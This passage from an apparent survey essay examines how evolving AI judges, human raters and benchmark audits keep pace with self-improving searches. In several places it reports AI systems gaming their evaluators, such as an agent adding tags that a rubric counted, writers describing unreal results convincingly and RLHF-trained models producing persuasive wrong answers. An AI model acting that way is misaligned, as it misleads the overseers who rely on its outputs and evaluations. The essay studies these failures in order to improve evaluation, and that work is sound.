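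RQGM's agent solved 23 of the 28 DeepSWE tasks, and HGM-H's solved 21. A pass rate near 80% on 28 tasks has a standard error of about 7.6 points, which is larger than the 7.1-point difference between the agents. When the language model used more reasoning effort, the lead shrank to one task. RQGM also used 587 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to find its agent, compared with 429 million for HGM-H. On Polyglot, RQGM used fewer tokens than HGM-H, but its agent solved only 3 more of the 166 tasks.

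The difference in paper acceptance rates is much larger than the sampling error, and it remains when RQGM's own reviewer is excluded (43.7% against 25.7%). The RQGM writer with a 40.5% acceptance rate came from a search that had used five times as many tokens as HGM-H's, but an earlier RQGM writer reached 38.8% with about the same number of tokens as HGM-H's.

It is less clear that the papers were better. All four reviewers on the panel are versions of GPT-5.5 with different instructions, so they may make the same errors, and no human expert read the papers. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of real papers, so a writer can get more papers accepted by describing research more convincingly, even if the results aren't real.

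For proofs, the ranking of RQGM's prover and the human-designed prover depends on the grader. RQGM's own grader gave full marks to 60% of its prover's proofs and 55% of the human-designed prover's. The other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45% of the RQGM prover's proofs, and both gave full marks to 55% of the human-designed prover's. RQGM's prover and grader evolved in the same search, which may have led the prover to write proofs that this grader scores highly. But with only 20 problems, a difference of 5 percentage points is a single proof. RQGM's prover still beats HGM-H's on average marks when RQGM's own grader is excluded.

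The ablations suggest that a fixed judge can stop giving the search useful information. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same paper reviewer throughout, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts no longer distinguished better papers from worse ones.

Other ablations are harder to interpret. Proof graders from the full method agreed with human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for graders from a run that never replaced the search's judge. But graders from another control that also kept the judge fixed reached 65.7%. These tests covered 548 proofs of only 20 problems, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

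### Accuracy on the anchor and accuracy on new work

The main objection to this scheme is that the anchor stays fixed while the agents' work changes. A new judge replaces the old one by being more accurate on the anchor, but the search then uses it on outputs that did not exist when people labelled the anchor. The bound on $Q$ doesn't cover those outputs, so a new judge can be more accurate on the anchor and still judge them poorly.

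The DeepSWE experiment allows a direct test of the reviewers, because programs can check the patches (proposed code changes) that the search produced. The experiment's anchor contained passing and failing patches by three other language models. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts during the search with the test results for the same patches. The table shows the last four distinct reviewers to serve as judge.

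| Reviewer | Anchor score | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.22 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| Fifth | 0.22 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Sixth | 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Seventh | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

The first three reviewers, not shown here, accepted at least 92.9% of failing patches. The change from the fifth reviewer to the sixth fits the objection. The anchor score rose from 0.22 to 0.36, but the sixth reviewer accepted passing and failing patches at the same rate, so its verdicts gave no information about which patches worked. The samples are small (the sixth reviewer judged 25 failing patches), and each reviewer judged a different mix of patches.

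Only the seventh reviewer, which applied each patch to a scratch copy of the code, clearly separated passing patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewers. It also accepted fewer of the passing patches, 47% compared with 89%. The average of its accuracy on passing and failing patches was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewers and 50% for guessing.

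So promotion on the anchor eventually produced a better judge of new work, but not at every step. The improvement came too late to explain the headline result, because the search had created its winning coding agent after only three replacements, when the judge still accepted nearly everything. The agent's advantage over HGM-H must have come mostly from something else, such as edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared, or chance.

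*The Blind Curator* (2026) examines agents that collect reusable skills and discard the bad ones. If the judge is too lenient and reports failures as passes, the agent loses the evidence it needs to discard a bad skill.

Higher anchor accuracy doesn't have to mean a stricter judge either. In the Polyglot search, successive code reviewers accepted fewer reasons for failing a patch, although the university's announcement describes a bar that keeps rising as the agents improve. One reviewer had instructions to prefer a pass when the evidence was balanced, and the last had instructions not to assume problems that the patch did not show. These rules may have been right for the anchor, which consisted of pull requests (changes that programmers submit for approval), but the search used them on an agent's solutions to Polyglot exercises.

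A fixed anchor still has the important advantage of not depending on the judge or the agents, so the two can't drift together and have their drift mistaken for progress. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a good anchor keeps judges accurate but also confines them to the distinctions it contains.

### Adding papers that the last judge accepted

For paper reviewing, Iacob and colleagues partly answer the objection by bringing the search's own outputs into the comparison. When a new reviewer takes over, the machine-written papers that the old one accepted form an adversarial pool. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

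$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P$$

where $p_+$ is the share of the anchor's good papers that it accepts, $p_-$ is the share of the anchor's bad papers that it rejects, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool that it rejects.

Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of the good papers, rejects 80% of the bad ones and rejects 40% of the pool, for a score of 0.70. Another accepts 70% of the good papers, rejects 90% of the bad ones and rejects 80% of the pool, for a score of 0.775. Both are 80% accurate on an anchor with equal numbers of good and bad papers, but the second scores higher because it rejects more of the pool. Extreme strictness lowers the score, though, and a reviewer that rejects everything gets only 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything.

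The aim was to correct a bias towards machine-written text. HGM-H's reviewer accepted 45% of the human papers in the test set, but between 64% and 86% of the papers by the three AI writers. The reviewer that RQGM selected with the pool accepted 32% of the human papers and 31% of those by RQGM's best writer. The claim that this reviewer is equally strict with people and machines is based on these last two rates.

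The acceptance rates don't match for every writer, though. The same reviewer accepted only 10% of the papers by HGM-H's writer, a third of its rate for human papers. Even when the rates are equal, they aren't evidence that the reviewer's verdicts are accurate, since nobody knows how many of the machine-written papers deserved acceptance.

The correction also made the reviewer less accurate on human papers. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 84% for RQGM's other reviewers and 88% for HGM-H's. A conference had accepted half of the 100 test papers. The reviewer accepted 32% of the 100, so with 80% accuracy it must have rejected 19 of the 50 papers the conference accepted and accepted one of the other 50.

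The pool partly answers the objection because it contains recent outputs of the search, including ones that may have exploited the old judge. But it has no new labels. RQGM assumes that a reviewer should reject every paper in the pool, although the old reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. This assumption, like the one that reference answers are always better, becomes less accurate as the writer improves.

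The pool also contains only accepted papers, so it can't be used to find good papers that the old reviewer rejected. Because RQGM replaces the pool each time, an exploit that fooled an earlier reviewer can disappear from it, whereas a hall of fame would keep such examples.

A changing pool weakens the promotion guarantee too. If replacing the pool changes no reviewer's score by more than $\delta$, the bound becomes

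$$Q_{\text{next}}(\text{new}) \ge Q_{\text{now}}(\text{old}) - 2\eta - \delta$$

With $\eta = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the score could fall by 0.16. Since the pool has a weight of one quarter, $\delta$ can't exceed 0.25.

To answer the objection fully, engineers would need correct labels for a sample of current outputs at each checkpoint. They could get labels for code from tests, as the comparison of DeepSWE reviewers did after the search, but somebody would have to read the papers to label them.

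### Other ways to anchor a changing judge

Three other methods use fewer labels than RQGM. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten tasks with reference answers. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to choose among finished versions of the judge but not to improve it. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels and has the judge inspect the results of the agent's actions.

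| Method | What decides whether to keep a new judge | Labels used during the search |
|---|---|---|
| RQGM | Score on a fixed anchor, plus the pool for paper reviewers | Human decisions, human marks or test results |
| *Who Grades the Grader?* | Agreement with ten labelled tasks and with other detectors | Labels that a model assigns by comparing outputs with references |
| *DUET* | An edit limit during updates, then the best result on a validation set | Validation labels, for selection and stopping only |
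| *Verify by Doing* | A fixed reviewer compares the old and new judges' findings | None |

The judge in *Who Grades the Grader?* is a combination of small detectors. Each detector looks for one kind of fault, and an output passes if the combination finds none. The search adds detectors for faults that the current judge misses and removes those that don't help. It scores a combination $e$ by

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\,A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda C(e)$$

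where $A_{\text{dev}}$ is agreement with the labels on the ten tasks, $A_{\text{train}}$ is agreement with the majority of the detectors on unlabelled outputs, and $C$ is the size of the combination.

The score includes the second term because a judge can easily fit ten tasks by chance. A judge with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten labels right. If $w$ is 0.5, a judge that matches all ten labels but agrees with the majority only half the time scores 0.71 before the penalty for size, while one that matches nine labels and agrees with the majority 90% of the time scores 0.85. The unlabelled outputs come from the agent being trained, so this check follows the search, but it can't detect a fault that most detectors miss.

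Zhang and colleagues used the evolving judge to train an agent's skills in programming, database queries and report writing. The agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did with the true tests or, for reports, the best available rubric. For example, if training with the true tests raised a score from 60 to 70, 88% of that improvement would raise it to 68.8. The judge collapsed into one that detected nothing useful when the researchers removed the safeguards based on the labelled tasks, but not when they removed the rules for adding and retiring detectors.

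They measured these results on a locked test set that the judge never used. However, they also tied the agent's rollback, which undoes harmful changes to its skills, to this set. If test results decided which changes were kept, the reported scores are somewhat too favourable.

In report writing, the agent learned to exploit the rubric by adding tags that the rubric counted. A stronger language model outside the loop exposed the problem by comparing the new reports with those from before training, and one additional detector fixed it. Zhang and colleagues then found a fault in this outside judge too. A judge with more information about the task preferred the new reports in 77% of the pairs it decided. An outside check like this can find an exploit that the anchor doesn't cover, but it becomes part of a slower loop once engineers use its findings to repair the judge.

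*DUET* updates the judge and the agent in alternate rounds. To update the judge, a separate agent reads the judge's reports and the work, then makes a limited number of changes to the judge's instructions without seeing reference answers. A labelled validation set determines when training stops and which versions to keep, so labels still influence the result. Gao, Pal and colleagues report similar performance with a fixed number of rounds and no validation set, which suggests the influence is small.

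*DUET* keeps old scores. The agent that makes the updates compares scores on the same task over time to decide which edits helped. If the judge became stricter between two scores, a good edit to the working agent could look harmful. But the history records which version of the judge gave each score, which should make this mistake easier to avoid.

*Verify by Doing* adapts the agent and the judge during a single task, then resets both for the next one. In one example, where the task was to prepare a budget spreadsheet, the first judge checked only the labels and headings. An updated version retrieved the expense and revenue cells so that the totals could be checked by recalculating them offline. A new judge replaces the old one only if a fixed language model, comparing their reports on the same outputs in both orders, prefers the new judge both times. Unlike a fixed anchor, this comparison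 uses current work.

Lin and colleagues describe the method as working without external feedback, meaning that it uses no benchmark scores or reference labels. But the judge does get outside information, because it can read the spreadsheet or the state of the application. The task's requirements, the model that compares the reports and the rules for accepting changes also stay fixed. Together these serve as an anchor, and a fairly good one when the goal is to put the right number in a cell. But if the judge and the model that compares the reports both misunderstand the requirements, nothing in the loop will correct them.

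The method in *Verify by Doing* completed 37.0% of 600 office tasks, averaged over three runs. The best competing method that didn't use benchmark feedback, an adaptation of RQGM, completed 33.7%. Lin and colleagues had replaced RQGM's labelled anchor with observations from the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about RQGM as designed. Keeping the judge's procedures fixed lowered the new method's result to 35.4%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs. A search that used the benchmark's own scores reached 42.6%.

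## People who select, label and repair the tests

People can supply a fixed set of labels before a search starts. While it runs, they can also choose which outputs it develops further, give judgements that a program uses to learn a measure, or inspect and repair the tests. But they work slowly and can be wrong.

### Selecting by eye in Picbreeder

In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function. The program shows a set of candidates, the person picks the ones they like, and the program mutates and combines these to make the next generation. This suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as an attractive picture. The main limit is the person's patience. According to a review by Takagi, cited in *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), one person normally keeps going for 10 to 20 generations.

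The Picbreeder website let many people share the work. A user saw 15 images at a time and chose one to 14 of them as parents. A small network drew each image, and the networks started simple and gained parts over the generations. Users could publish an image they liked, and anyone else could then "branch" it, evolving a copy further while the original stayed on the site.

The site opened in August 2007. Three years later it had just over 500 registered users and over 7,500 published images, the product of more than 155,000 selections. The average published image took 20 generations in its own session, but 151 counting all its ancestors. Of the 763 top-rated images, 98% needed more than 20 generations in total. Branching avoided user fatigue by allowing these long lineages without requiring more work from any one person.

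The ratings also show what the site would have lost by breeding only from top-rated images. A top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for images in general, but those children made up only about 282 of the 763 top-rated images. The other 63% had either no parent or one that was not top-rated. Secretan and colleagues conclude that the site should keep every image, because an unpopular one may have popular descendants.

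An image's total number of generations barely correlated with its average rating (0.09). Secretan and colleagues compare this to traditional art, where people still admire old classics. Users may also have judged each image against whatever else was on the site, so that the same rating required a better image in 2010 than in 2007. Fitness scores in coevolution are hard to compare over time for the same reason. The ratings were also sparse, at 1.4 per image.

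Picbreeder aimed to collect images that interested at least one user, so a user's choice couldn't be wrong. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether its users kept pace with the search. But people can make mistakes when they select for something other than their own taste, such as whether a proof is correct.

The crowd was also smaller than it looks, because most visitors only viewed images. Ten users published over half of the top-rated images, and one person published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the collection.

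### How much of a search people can check

Picbreeder's users together made about 140 selections a day. Most automated searches are much faster than that. Suppose that each day a search produces 10,000 outputs and a team can make 200 careful judgements, so the team checks 2% of the outputs. If the search becomes ten times faster and the team stays the same size, it checks 0.2%.

Labeling a smaller share of the outputs hardly affects an estimate of the error rate, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many outputs people label, not on how many the search produced.

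The search's speed matters more for how quickly people can respond. If engineers need 200 new labels to update the evaluator, the slow search produces 10,000 outputs between updates and the fast one produces 100,000. A search that learns as it goes can move much further in that time, and an exploit can spread more widely before anybody reads an example. To keep the slow search's ratio of labels to outputs, the team would have to produce 2,000 labels a day instead of 200. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 63 people working eight-hour days, instead of about six.

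Careful judgement often takes several readers as well. If five people read each output, 200 judgements cover 40 outputs, or 0.4% of the slow search and 0.04% of the fast one.

Engineers can ask people to judge only part of each generation, or only every few generations, and have a program score the rest. The program then needs its own measure, which it can learn from people's preferences, as a reward model does, or from other kinds of judgement.

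### Teaching a program what counts as different

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used judgements of similarity in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. Their method, QDHF, is for searches that keep the best solution of each kind instead of one overall winner. Such a search needs a measure of how solutions differ. The position of the tip is an obvious choice for a robot arm, but it is much less clear what to measure for pictures of a bear in a national park.

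For each judgement, someone looks at three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program places every solution at a point $z$ on a two-dimensional map. If the person picks the second, the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\right)$$

where $D$ is distance on the map and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the second solution is 2 units from the first, and the third is 1.5 units away. The loss is then 1.5. Training adjusts the map until the third solution is at least one unit further away than the second, where the loss reaches zero. The search divides the map into cells and keeps the best solution in each.

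The first judgements are about random solutions, which are mostly poor. As the search finds better ones, the first map may describe them badly. QDHF therefore trains the map at the first iteration and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, adding a quarter of the judgements each time. The new judgements are about solutions from the current archive, and the old ones stay in the training data. After each update, the search re-sorts its solutions on the new map. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the map stays the same for the last 500.

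The table compares QDHF with a map trained once, on random solutions, and with the true measure of position. The two tasks were to find ways for an arm to reach different points and to steer a robot to different places in a maze. The score combines quality with coverage of the true positions, and higher is better.

| Measure of difference | Arm, all solutions found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions found | Maze, final archive |
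|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned once | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Updated during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the arm task, updating the map closed 89% of the gap between the fixed map and the true measure, counting every solution the search found. Both versions used 1,000 judgements, so the gain came from collecting them later. Results were weaker for the final archives. A learned map can put two very different solutions in the same cell, and the search then discards one. In the maze, the updated map's archive scored slightly lower than the fixed map's.

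In both tasks, a program that knew the true positions supplied the judgements, so they contained no errors from fatigue or confusion. When Ding and colleagues reversed 20% of the arm judgements at random, the score for all solutions fell from 72.5 to 62.6, still better than the fixed map with perfect labels. But people's mistakes are rarely random. If most labellers overlook the same difference, the map will not include it, however many judgements they make.

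Ding and colleagues also used QDHF to generate images. In a blind study, people preferred QDHF's images in 58.4% of cases and the baseline's in 31.9%. For the baseline, the same generator produced images at random, and a program chose among them by how well they matched the prompt. The study didn't test a version with a fixed map, so it can't show whether updating the map helped.

People also gave no new judgements during the image search. Instead, DreamSim, a model trained on human comparisons, predicted 10,000 judgements, and it was never updated. It seems to have failed on pictures of a city, where the results looked less varied than intended. Ding and colleagues think that DreamSim did not generalise well to such scenes. Retraining the map on current outputs can't correct this, because the labels for those outputs also come from DreamSim.

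### Auditing a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Even if developers never train on it, they use it to decide which models and methods to pursue, so the industry acts as a slow search with the benchmark as its evaluator.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass tests from the original project. In 2024, OpenAI chose the 500 from a pool of 1,699 after three software engineers had checked each one. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models had reached a limit or the remaining problems were flawed.

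In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name in one case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

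OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, or 16.4%, plus any flawed ones among the 362 that the audit left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If correct solutions to those 82 could pass only by luck, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 83.6%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

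But some of the answers were in the models' training data. Every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Further gains in score could therefore come from memorization as much as skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, then a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Engineers, in groups of five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that overall about 30% of the tasks are broken.

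If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

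The engineers looked only at the 286 tasks that the filter had picked, so they could not find faults in the other 445. An independent audit of the full set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

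FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and mostly kept private, had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

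### Saturated tests and invalid tests

A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. It is invalid when its verdicts are wrong, or when models can pass without the ability it is meant to measure. Either problem can make progress appear to stop, but they need different repairs.

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solves all the other tasks scores 80 and seems to have room to improve. Adding harder tasks would not fix this. Repairing the faulty tests could raise the same model's score to 100 and reveal that the benchmark was saturated.

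Something like this may have happened with FrontierMath's Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, which is consistent with solving 42 of the 43 problems left after the June correction. The model would probably have scored much lower on the uncorrected version, and people might have mistaken the test's errors for a limit on what AI could do.

Engineers can keep a saturated test to check whether later models lose old abilities. They have to repair or discard an invalid test, and its existing scores are suspect. To tell which kind they have, they can read some of the tasks that every model fails, which would reveal tests that reject good work. They also need to read some passing solutions, since weak tests and copied answers don't show up among the failures.

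Even a sound replacement may not last long. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose goals the player has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes extensive testing with people, who could solve every game. In March 2026, frontier AI models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which left just over a third of the range for measuring further progress.

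That figure is for the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. With a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% on the standard harness. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that changing two settings tripled its own scores. The harness is part of the evaluator, so changing it makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, just as replacing a judge does.

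Using questions that nobody has answered can make a test last longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose the ones he considered both important and difficult. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Within about two months, Epoch AI listed 17 as solved, with or without AI.

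This also eases the shortage of human time, because people choose and state each problem once and a program can then check any number of attempts. The remaining risk is a mistake in a statement, which would lead Lean to accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. AI wrote the formal versions of 18 problems, and Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review them. Few goals outside mathematics can be stated precisely enough to be checked this way.

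### When the people are wrong

Audits rely on people noticing faults, and people can miss many of them. Three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but later reviewers found at least 82 flawed ones. Reviewers can miss the same faults, as the judges in an ensemble do. Someone who reads a description with its tests may not notice that the description leaves something out, and the next reader can easily miss it too. A capable model's failed attempts gave OpenAI a better idea of where to look for flaws.

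People who rate answers face a harder problem, because the search adapts to them. In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people only minutes to check a language model's answers, before and after RLHF. After training, the answers were more convincing but no more correct, and people approved more of the wrong ones. By the definition of keeping pace, these raters fell behind. The models were much weaker than today's and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may be different now. But if people reward whatever persuades them, training will still favour persuasive mistakes that they can't detect.

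The 2026 audits give some idea of how well AI can help raters. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents and the engineers overlapped on 74% of the categories the agents had assigned. They disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agent-led process found this fault in only 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed over half of the tests that let incomplete work through, which are the ones a search can exploit. No third source settled who was right, and OpenAI describes the agents' labels as conservative.

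The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged about a third of the problems, and the final correction covered 42%. Some of the additional corrections may have been for minor errors, so the difference doesn't show how many serious errors the AI missed. In both cases, AI made a large audit practical, and people still changed the result.

This evidence is about finding faults in tests, which aren't optimized to hide them. Training a model to please its raters can reward it for hiding mistakes in its answers, and an assistant built on a similar model may miss the same mistakes. The engineers in the SWE-bench Pro audit had to form their own opinion before they read the AI's analysis. Raters could do the same, so that the assistant points out problems without deciding the verdict.

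### Changing the goal

One could object that error rates don't measure the most important thing people contribute, which is the ability to decide that the goal itself was wrong. A fixed anchor can't do this. Someone who starts Picbreeder hoping for a picture of an insect may see the beginnings of a face and pursue that instead. They fail at the original goal but get a picture they like better. Bloom's choice of problems is another example. He judged which results would matter to mathematics, and he couldn't have learned that from accuracy on older benchmarks, however high.

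The objection is right about who should set the goal, but it is hard to tell a considered change of mind from the effects of the search. If a company's annotators read long, confident answers every day for months, they may come to prefer them. They might have learned something about what users need, or just got used to the model's style. Either way, they agree with the model more, so the measured error falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering applies to people too.

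The person who changes the goal may also have an interest in the result. OpenAI audited benchmarks that it uses to promote its own models. It also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, as Epoch AI discloses. The audits may still be correct, and an independent audit of SWE-bench Pro also found many unsolvable tasks. But a developer has more reason to look for faults in the tasks its model fails than in the tasks its model passes.

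Keeping the old anchor after the goal changes makes such problems easier to detect. Engineers can score old and new outputs under both standards to see how much of an apparent improvement comes from the new standard. They can also ask people who have never seen the search's outputs whether they would make the same change. If only the regular annotators want it, seeing those outputs may have influenced their judgment.
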